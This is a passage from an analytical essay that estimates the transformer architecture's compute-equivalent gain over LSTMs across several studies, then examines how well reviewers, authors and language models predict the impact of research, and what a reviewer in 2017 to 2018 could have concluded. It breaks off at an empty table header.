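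Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This suggests that the transformer's advantage depends partly on how much text a model must take into account, which the grammar tests of 2018 could not show because they used only single sentences. They compared the two designs by number of parameters, so their result doesn't measure a gain in compute efficiency.

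A year later, Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared the designs by compute, though on speech. At Amazon, they trained networks to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands. Reducible error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving it took about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the transformer's error fell faster and would eventually drop below theirs.

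The 2017 Baidu study had found equal exponents whenever it compared architectures. Droppo and Elibol's result was evidence that the transformer was an exception, at least for sound. By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

### Estimates from published results

Other researchers worked from results that were already in print. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the transformer with the encoder-decoder network that Sutskever and colleagues built in 2014. That network took about $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train. Vaswani and colleagues told them that the base transformer reached the same French score about 20 percent of the way through its own run of $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, so the gain is

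$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61.$$

The same calculation for Google's 2016 system gives a gain of 9. The figure of 61 is much larger because the 2014 network had no attention. Treating 61 as the transformer's contribution means counting three years of progress by the whole field, compared with roughly one year for the figure of 9.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took a statistical approach. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. To these they fitted the curve

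$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}},$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ and $D_{\text{eff}}$ are a model's parameters and training tokens, multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Extended over the nine years to 2023, that makes algorithms roughly 22,000 times as efficient.

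To isolate the transformer's effect, they multiplied the error of every transformer in the data by an additional constant, which they estimated in the fit. By this estimate, transformers had 4.6 percent lower error than other designs. Because error falls slowly with compute on their curve, other designs would need 7.2 times the compute to match that reduction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gains multiply, so each one's share depends on its logarithm. With the total gain rounded to 20,000-fold, the transformer's share is $\ln 7.2 / \ln 20{,}000$, or about 20 percent. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

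In their conclusion, Ho and colleagues put the transformer's share at "more than 10%", which matches the bottom of the confidence interval, since $\ln 3.3 / \ln 20{,}000$ is 12 percent. Some later work cites them for a 60-fold gain, but they were only quoting Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61. The 20 percent is a share of algorithmic progress alone. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the overall improvement to larger models and more data.

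An important limitation is that Ho and colleagues used a single constant for all transformers, which assumes that the transformer's relative lead is the same at every scale. They also tried curves whose exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well, so it is unclear from their data whether the lead grows. They did not control for how much text each model could take in at once.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the gain at 20 to 50 times. They trained small transformers to test later refinements, but they trained no LSTMs and took the transformer's own figure from results that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The lower end is $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP divided by the base model's $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, and the upper end is $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ divided by the big model's $2.3 \times 10^{19}$.

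Both larger numbers are for ensembles of the convolutional network ConvS2S, so they reflect the number of models as well as the design. Against a single ConvS2S network, the same ratios are 2.9 and 6.5. These ratios underestimate the gain, because the transformer also scored higher than the single network, but 20 to 50 is probably too high. Neither pair of numbers measures the gain over LSTMs.

### Small LSTMs and transformers side by side

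The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT. They looked for the improvements that would explain a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. When they tested well-known refinements on a small transformer, most gave less than a twofold gain. Even with generous allowances for data and other changes they did not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

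The researchers suspected that some gains grow with scale, so they trained three families of networks to test this. The first was a one-layer LSTM of a kind available before 2017, the second was a transformer with roughly the techniques of 2017, and the third was a transformer with refinements from later years. All learned to predict text from the same web collection, with learning rates tuned separately for each family. The LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters, and the transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million.

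| Network | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 techniques | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern techniques | 0.093 |

At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 200 and 80, equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely tokens, so the models at either loss wrote nothing close to good English. The widening gap agrees with the exponents. By the formula for $f(C)$, the gain should grow by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, and the LSTM's compute differs about a hundredfold between the two measurements.

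The two transformers had nearly the same exponent, and the modern one was only 1.33 times as efficient as the 2017 one. Gundlach and colleagues had also measured the gain from each refinement separately, and those gains multiply to 3.55, so the refinements overlap. Most of the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore came from the 2017 design.

They then extended the fitted curves far beyond the experiments. At the compute of leading models in 2017, the gain over the LSTM comes to about 77. At the $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP they took as typical of notable models in 2023, it comes to 352. Other changes bring the estimated total to 3,360:

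| Change | Gain | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The first share is $\ln 352 / \ln 3{,}360 = 5.86 / 8.12$. The second row refers to the 2022 finding that model size and training data should grow together. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models, and the figure of 352 assumes that developers followed that advice. A transformer trained with the better balance would have a gain of about 1,300 over the LSTM (352 × 3.7).

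The 72 percent also depends on the total used. Ho and colleagues estimated a total of 22,000, which is 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360. Against the larger total, the transformer's share is 59 percent. The share also falls if other changes were worth more than the table lists. The last row includes a gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites later research that estimated this gain at 7 or even 20 and found that it, too, grows with scale. With a gain of 7, the transformer's share would be about 63 percent.

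An experiment from September 2026 supports the idea that changes to the model since GPT-2 have mattered less. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired training recipes published in different years with text collections from different years, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient and better data made it 12 times as efficient. They scored models on multiple-choice questions instead of loss, so their figures can't simply be multiplied by those of Gundlach and colleagues. But better data plausibly explains much of the missing factor of 6.5.

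### How far to trust the extrapolation

The gains of 7.9 and 29 were measured, but those of 77 and 352 are extrapolations, because no one has trained an LSTM of this kind at those scales. GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in the MIT experiments, and the 2023 estimate holds only if the curves stay straight over at least four more orders of magnitude of compute.

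Small errors in the exponents change the total enormously over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent in each direction. The total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the curves to the measured values at $10^{16}$ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they changed only the exponents and let the curves move. In most of these scenarios, the transformer and the better balance of size and data still account for most of the progress, so that finding is more robust than any of the estimates.

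The choice of LSTM raises further doubts because, judging by the reported sizes, nearly all of the largest LSTM's parameters were in its table of token vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 384 numbers, that table takes up 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had some 16 million parameters outside its table. Exponents measured on networks with such different proportions may not hold for larger models, where the table is a small share of the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues themselves list small models and the treatment of these tables among the reasons Kaplan and colleagues got some exponents wrong.

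Gundlach and colleagues checked their choice of a one-layer LSTM, and two layers did worse at every size they tried. But a giant LSTM would have had more layers, as Google's 2016 system did with 16. The LSTM's training also sent the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens of a passage. On the other hand, 128 tokens is very short, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that the transformer's advantage shows up later in a text, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

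Readers have disagreed about how much the study proves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. Anson Ho, whose own estimate the study revises, found the argument persuasive but wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it depends on "heroically extrapolating" from small experiments. The evidence better supports Ho's view. The study shows convincingly that this LSTM scaled worse than these transformers over the range tested, and makes it likely that the gap kept growing for a while. It doesn't establish whether the gap in 2023 was a factor of 50, 350 or 5,000.

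Some reports of the study give different numbers because they rely on an earlier version. Forethought quotes gains of about 6, 28 and 91, where the current version has 7.9, 29 and 77. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 2025 compute levels instead of 2023 levels, and attributes 91 percent of the gains to the transformer and the better balance together.

### Why the estimates differ so much

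| Source of the estimate | Rival | Task | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2014 network without attention | Translation | 61 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Google's 2016 system | Translation | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues | All other designs in the data | Predicting text | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Convolutional ensembles | Translation | 20 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | One-layer LSTM | Predicting text | 7.9 and 29 |
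| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | One-layer LSTM | Predicting text | 77 (2017), 352 (2023) |
| Chen and colleagues' figures from 2018 | Improved recurrent network | Translation | about 1 |

The last row is calculated from the training times and speeds that Chen and colleagues published for RNMT+, their improved recurrent network. Multiplying GPU-hours by sentence pairs per second and by operations per pair shows that RNMT+ used about 8 percent more arithmetic than the big transformer on French and 10 percent less on German. RNMT+ scored slightly higher on both. The transformer therefore had no clear advantage in FLOP over the best recurrent translator of 2018.

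This is consistent with the estimate of 77 for about the same period, because the MIT group's LSTM lacked the many layers, several attention heads and layer normalization that RNMT+ had. RNMT+ also borrowed from "Attention Is All You Need", so the paper still contributed something.

### The case for a smaller contribution

Some people who study the pace of AI progress doubt that the transformer was a great leap. They argue that an invention worth years of progress should have sped up improvement on benchmarks, but the best models on Penn Treebank improved at roughly the same rate from 2014 through 2018, with no obvious jump when the first transformer language models arrived.

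Ho and colleagues ran a similar test, estimating the rate of algorithmic progress before and after various dates. They estimated much faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it, but found only small differences when they divided the data at other years. They did not regard this as strong evidence of a dramatic speed-up, and their data were too sparse to rule out a modest one. When they excluded transformers to measure how fast everything else had improved, the estimate became too noisy to use.

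Smooth benchmark curves are weaker evidence against a large contribution from the transformer than they seem. If the transformer's gain grows with compute, as the MIT experiments suggest, it would have been modest on the small models of 2017 and grown over the following years as models used more compute, without a jump in any single year. Penn Treebank, with only about a million words, is also too small to show much of the benefit of a design that improves with scale. A steady trend may even require a series of new designs, each taking over as the previous one stops improving.

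A better argument for the sceptics is that attention is older than the transformer. Any comparison with a plain LSTM, including the one by Gundlach and colleagues, therefore counts some gains from earlier work as the transformer's. An LSTM with attention over its earlier states would probably have fallen less far behind the transformer late in a text. No study has yet compared how such a network, a plain LSTM and a transformer scale on ordinary text.

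Whitfill (2025) raised a statistical objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointing out that Ho and colleagues' curve assumes all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit will attribute part of the methods' effect to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If they use less data, the fit will overestimate it. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

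Whitfill could not establish which case applies but found a hint in the exponent for data. It is about 0.37 in controlled experiments on transformers, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04, which would mean that they overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument and noted that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

One such reason is that the experiments subtracted irreducible loss, while Ho and colleagues' preferred curve included it, which flattens the curve and lowers the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also included it but kept their methods fixed, and they got an exponent of 0.095 for data. Compared with that exponent, the overstatement is a factor of about 2.4 instead of nine.

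Even the smaller correction would substantially reduce the transformer's estimated gain. Ho and colleagues used these exponents to convert a 4.6 percent lower error into a gain of 7.2. If both exponents should be 2.4 times as large and the 4.6 percent is right, the gain is only about 2.3, which is below their confidence interval. This calculation is rough, since a corrected fit would probably change the 4.6 percent as well.

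Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own estimate. He still thinks that progress has been several-fold a year, because different methods and individual examples suggest it. Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the algorithm themselves. The MIT study did this, so it avoids the bias, but its models are tiny.

### What would have happened without the paper

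The transformer's gain over LSTMs measures how much it improved on the models researchers already had. How much the paper changed history also depends on what they would have invented without it.

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that pace, if nobody had invented a replacement for the LSTM, developers would have needed about 1.4 years to make up for a 7.2-fold efficiency gain, 3.1 years for a 77-fold gain, and 4.2 years for a 352-fold gain. These estimates assume that companies would have spent as freely on a less efficient design. They also leave out the LSTM's step-by-step processing, which would have made the largest training runs very slow however many chips a company bought.

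But without the transformer, researchers would surely have kept inventing other designs. Recurrent networks have improved a great deal since 2017, even though most of the field was working on something else. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose arithmetic grows only in proportion to the length of the text. For the same compute, the best xLSTM models performed better than the best transformers. They were also larger, and were trained on a similar amount of text. Models of equal size performed about equally well when each design had the ideal amount of training for its size.

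That last result suggests that recurrence was not what limited the old LSTMs. A good recurrent design seems to perform about as well as a transformer with the same number of parameters, and it uses less compute because it doesn't compare every token with every other. Danieli and colleagues' results with large recurrent networks suggest the same.

Many developers now combine the two approaches. State-space models, a relative of recurrent networks, also carry a fixed-size state through the text but use a simpler update that computers can calculate in parallel during training. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025, the largest of which has 56 billion parameters, replace most attention layers with state-space layers. They keep a few attention layers because a fixed-size state is bad at recalling exact details from far back in the text. So attention still appears to do something that the alternatives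 don't fully replace, though a model needs it in only a few layers.

The new recurrent designs arrived six or more years after the transformer. Their developers drew on what the field had learned from training transformers, such as where to put normalization and how to balance model size with data, and some designed their networks specifically to imitate attention with fewer computing resources. Without the paper, those lessons and designs might have come later too, so the new networks do not show that laboratories could have had them in 2018.

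Without the 2017 paper, someone else might still have invented the transformer. Forethought argues that an advantage that grows with scale becomes harder to miss as budgets rise. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by enough for anyone trying one to notice. The ingredients were available before that paper, since self-attention had already been published and ConvS2S had shown that a translation model could work without recurrence.

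This argument assumes that budgets would have risen without transformers, but they rose partly because transformers kept improving as laboratories spent more on them. A laboratory that scaled up LSTMs might have seen disappointing returns and stopped long before reaching the scale at which a rival design became obvious. Pretrained LSTMs, including the one OpenAI compared with GPT-1, had good results in 2018, which makes such a stop less likely in the first few years. Those results would have been good reason to build a model several times larger, though perhaps not one a thousand times larger.

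Without the transformer, a delay of one to three years in the growth of large language models seems more likely than no delay or a delay of a decade. Closely related architectures already existed in 2017, which suggests a short delay, but competitive recurrent networks took six years to build, which suggests a longer one. Nobody can test this, and the compute-equivalent gains don't settle it, because they compare the transformer with the LSTM and not with whatever would have been developed next.

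## How well experts predict the impact of research

Researchers could measure the transformer's advantage over older networks only years after the paper appeared. Whether it is fair to fault readers in 2017 for missing it depends on how well experts can generally predict the impact of research. The controlled studies test narrower skills than predicting capability impact, which is how much a piece of research improves what AI systems can later do. They test whether reviewers agree with one another, whether review scores correlate with later citations, and whether people or language models can pick the better of two ideas.

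### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NIPS (now NeurIPS), Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43, or 26 percent. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5 percent. The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This share is uncertain because so few papers were accepted, and the true agreement on accepted papers could be anywhere from 38 percent to a little over 60.

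Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to personal opinion. They split the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ into three parts,

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So once the chairs had corrected for generosity, half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

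The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported that the committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of the papers, compared with the 35.1 percent expected by chance. Again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but its decisions had not become noticeably less consistent.

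The committees agreed much less on which papers deserved special attention. One chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, with three in common. Random choices would have overlapped by about one. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee chose, the other rejected 26 outright. This suggests that we can infer very little about the transformer paper's merits from its being an ordinary poster in 2017.

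Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which was the closest they came in these experiments to judging a paper's effect on the world. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. If a rule restricted research based on such flags, the papers it restricted would depend heavily on who reviewed them.

All of this measures agreement, which is necessary for good judgement but doesn't guarantee it. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references.

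### Review scores and later citations

To see whether the reviewers had been right, Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other papers had cited the 2014 submissions by 2021. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could find, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

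That conclusion is a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. But a correlation of 0.22 is also weak, since it accounts for only 5 percent of the variation. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

The 2014 review form asked reviewers whether a paper could "potentially have a major impact" on part of the community. Their answers correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16, and the two committees' answers correlated with each other at only 0.27. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written.

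In larger samples, too, review scores were only weakly related to impact. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found a correlation of 0.15 between scores and citations for 4,920 accepted papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and about 0.1 or less for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used the citation network to estimate how much each of 22,302 ICLR submissions had disrupted earlier lines of work. Review scores had practically no relation to this measure. About 10.3 percent of the rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5 percent of the accepted ones.

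Authors may know more about their papers' likely impact than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers with several submissions to the 2023 ICML conference to rank their own papers before review, then tracked citations to 1,527 papers for 16 months. Papers that an author ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors, and seven had been rejected by the conference.

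The advantage of authors' rankings over review scores is less secure than these figures suggest. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' favourite but scored lower than their other submissions. The comparison among accepted papers covers only 280 authors, so that one paper can account for roughly the whole difference between rankings and scores. Among rejected papers, which don't include it, rankings still predicted citations clearly better than scores did. Even so, only about 4 percent of the papers authors ranked first passed 100 citations.

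Citations are only a rough measure of how much a paper improves AI capabilities. A survey or a data set can be cited thousands of times without making any system more capable, and a company can benefit from a technique without citing anyone. The studies of recent papers also follow them for only a year or two, and a design like the transformer has only begun to spread by then.

### Knowing how it turned out

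Anyone who now asks whether the transformer's importance was foreseeable already knows that it became important, and that knowledge can distort their judgement. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, described the first well-known experiments on this effect. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, but the sentence was false for three of these groups.

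Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, with four different events and 80 to 100 students each time. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one round, students who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent. On average, reading that an outcome happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger when the outcome had seemed unlikely.

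The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Someone who knows about ChatGPT may likewise find the transformer paper's lines on parallel training more important than they seemed in 2017.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked another 94 to guess how students who didn't know the ending had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. This last task resembles judging today what a reviewer in 2017 should have seen.

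People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, people who believed an event had happened remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. This is another reason to discount what Google's and OpenAI's staff have recalled about 2017.

The size of the hindsight effect is uncertain. FORRT's database of repeated studies lists one successful replication and two failures in its entry for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues ran the successful one in 2021 with 890 participants, far more than Fischhoff had in any one experiment. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original result has low replicability. Fischhoff's experiments used students rather than specialists, and short stories with four given endings,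 none of them very rare. The experiments give a reason to distrust confident claims that the transformer's success was obvious, but they don't measure anyone's skill at forecasting research.

### Picking the better of two

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested that skill directly. Forecasters saw pairs of competing methods from AI papers, without the results, and had to say which method would win on more of the paper's benchmarks. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than its training data. For comparison, 25 language researchers judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five researchers assigned to each pair, and spent about nine minutes on each.

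In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used public leaderboards and limited each question to a single benchmark. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict, from titles and abstracts, which paper would have more citations.

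| Study | Question | Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which idea wins on more benchmarks? | Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | Same | Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 45 | 64.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Same | Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Mule and colleagues | Which idea scores higher on one benchmark? | GPT-5, no special training | 869 | 61.1% |
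| Mule and colleagues | Same | Small trained model | 869 | 77.1% |
| Tong and colleagues | Which paper has more citations? | Trained model | 1,000 | 82.7% |
| Tong and colleagues | Same, papers from 2025 | Trained model | 904 | 83.1% |

The experts were right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, which is no better than the 50 percent expected from chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raised the figure only to 60 percent. The trained model got 29 of the 45 right, which is suggestive evidence that it predicts better than the experts. Its result on 1,585 pairs is much firmer evidence that past experiments contain patterns a forecaster can learn. On unpublished ideas, the model scored 63.6 percent.

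Reviewers also find it hard to judge an idea before anyone has carried it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from either experts or a language model. Once the work was done, review scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

These questions are still much easier than predicting capability impact. In 2017 the equivalent of Wen and colleagues' test would have been to predict whether a transformer would beat a convolutional network at translation. The paper reported the answer, which gave no indication of what the design would do for language models years later. Tong and colleagues come closer by asking about influence, but they made their main test easier by using only pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least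 32 more.

A model may also recognise a famous paper instead of forecasting its success, as *SciImpact* (2026) warns about its own benchmark. Asking a current model to assess the transformer paper would therefore not show whether it can predict impact. The same problem affects *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026), which compared models' ratings of 107,615 biotechnology papers with how often patents later cited them. Citations in patents are closer to practical use than citations in other papers, and the models picked out high-impact papers better than chance. But the papers date from 1980 to 2015, so the models could have learned from later texts which ones had mattered.

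In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) forecast citation counts for recent AI papers using only information available at publication, including the text, the references and the authors' records. Their best system ranked papers moderately well by citations in the first 12 months, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.44, so the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The average error was 4.3 citations, while the average paper received 5.8. Ajith and colleagues attribute the large errors to the few papers that collect far more citations than the rest.

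### Five important papers in 10,000

Papers that matter enormously are harder to identify than papers that do somewhat better than average, partly because there are so few of them. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 papers will greatly raise what AI can do, and that a reviewer correctly classifies 90 percent of the important papers and 90 percent of the others. That would be far better than anything in the studies above. The reviewer flags 4.5 of the five important papers on average, but also 10 percent of the other 9,995, which is about 1,000. The chance that a flagged paper is important is

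$$\frac{0.9 \times 5}{0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 9{,}995} = \frac{4.5}{1{,}004} \approx 0.45\%.$$

| Accuracy on both kinds of paper | Important papers flagged | Other papers flagged | Chance that a flagged paper is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 3.9 | 2,299 | 0.17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| 99% | 5.0 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 10 | 33% |

The 77 percent figure is only an illustration, because choosing between two ideas is a different task from flagging one paper among thousands. Overall accuracy is also a misleading goal, since a reviewer who never flags anything is right about 99.95 percent of the papers but misses all five that matter.

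If a second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, requiring both to flag a paper would cut the false alarms from about 1,000 to 100 and still catch four of the five. But reviewers read the same paper and lack the same facts about the future, so they will often make the same mistakes.

It is also hard to tell who is good at predicting which papers will be enormously successful. A reviewer who misses 45 percent of such papers on average still has a 5 percent chance of catching all five. With only a handful of cases per decade, it is difficult to distinguish skill from luck, and neither people nor models have many examples to learn from. An average paper's success depends largely on things that are visible at publication, such as its topic and its authors' reputations. An enormous success usually also needs later events, such as cheaper chips or someone else's invention, which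 reviewers can't foresee by reading the paper carefully.

A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time could still help decide which papers deserve a closer look, since important papers would be nine times as common among those the reviewer flagged as among all 10,000. But restricting every flagged paper would hold back about 220 ordinary papers for every important one.

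## What a reviewer could have concluded in 2017

The odds that any given paper will matter greatly are low, but a reviewer in 2017 could also read the transformer paper, compare it with rival designs and follow the experiments that came after it. An ex-ante reviewer, someone who judges a paper's effect on AI capabilities using only what is known at the time, might have considered four claims about the transformer. In order of increasing strength, they are:

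- It trains translation models more cheaply.
- It will replace recurrent networks in language work.
- Its advantage grows with scale.
- It will lead to general-purpose systems.

The claim about scale matters most for a rule that restricts research by its expected impact. A design whose advantage grows with scale becomes more valuable each time laboratories buy more chips, whereas one that saves the same share of compute at every size gives the field a one-time gain.

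### June 2017: the preprint

In June a reviewer could read the translation scores, the amount of computation used in training and the comparison of model sizes. An early version of the preprint also included the parsing test, which may be where Reviewer 1 learned of it. OpenAI had also published its sentiment neuron work, so a reviewer could know that a network can learn useful things just by predicting text.

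A reviewer with access to both Google and OpenAI would have found some bold hopes for the transformer but, as far as anyone has shown, no data to back them. Only Google's staff could have known of Vaswani's hunch about speech and vision or Shazeer's reported proposal to replace the search index, and only OpenAI's staff could have known that Sutskever, by his own later account, wanted to use the design for next-token prediction. Uszkoreit recalls striking behaviour from the early models, but no measurements of it are public.

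The evidence supported the claim that the transformer trains translation models with less compute, although the big model had used as much compute on German as Google's 2016 system. It was a reasonable bet that the design would replace recurrent networks in translation, but its value for most other language work was unknown. There was almost no evidence about scale. The smallest transformer, with 28 million parameters, had scored 24.5 BLEU, and the largest, with 213 million, had scored 26.4. Without scores for recurrent networks of matching sizes, a reviewer could not tell whether the transformer's lead grew with size. The idea that the transformer would lead to general-purpose systems was speculation.

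### December 2017: the conference

By the time of the conference, anyone could download the code, and Kaiser had reported good translation after one day of training on a single GPU. Google had published its pronoun examples, and the NIPS reviewers had described many attempts to replicate the work. A reviewer could therefore be more certain that the transformer was a practical and efficient translator.

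The evidence about scale had become slightly worse for the transformer. In the same week, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reported that better architectures lowered a model's error but didn't change how fast the error fell with more data. The study didn't test a transformer, but it was the best available evidence on how architecture and scale interact. A careful reviewer should therefore have been a little less inclined in December than in June to expect the transformer's advantage to grow with scale. That inference would have been reasonable, although later experiments suggest that it was wrong.

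Google had one important unpublished result, a Wikipedia generator that appeared in January 2018 and was presumably working by December. A reviewer who had seen Google's draft would have had evidence of the transformer's generality about a month before everyone else. At OpenAI, Radford had begun experimenting with the transformer.

### June 2018: GPT-1

Over the next six months, other work showed that recurrent networks were still competitive. Chen and colleagues' improved recurrent network matched the transformer at translation, which reduced the transformer's saving to about half the hardware time. Tran and colleagues found that small LSTMs handled grammar better than transformers did. ELMo and ULMFiT showed that pretraining worked well with recurrent networks.

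OpenAI then used one pretrained transformer, GPT-1, for twelve data sets, and it beat an LSTM trained the same way by 5.6 points on average. This result was the first good reason to prefer the transformer for language work in general. It was also a first sign of a general-purpose system, though that owed more to pretraining than to the architecture. OpenAI had compared the two designs at only one size, so the claim about scale still had not been tested directly.

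A reviewer could have expected larger models without inside knowledge, because OpenAI had already announced that it saw "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data. OpenAI's staff presumably had plans for GPT-2 by then, and Google's were probably working on BERT, which came out four months later. At most, a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was becoming a general method for language tasks and that the transformer was probably the best network for it.

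| Claim | June 2017 | December 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
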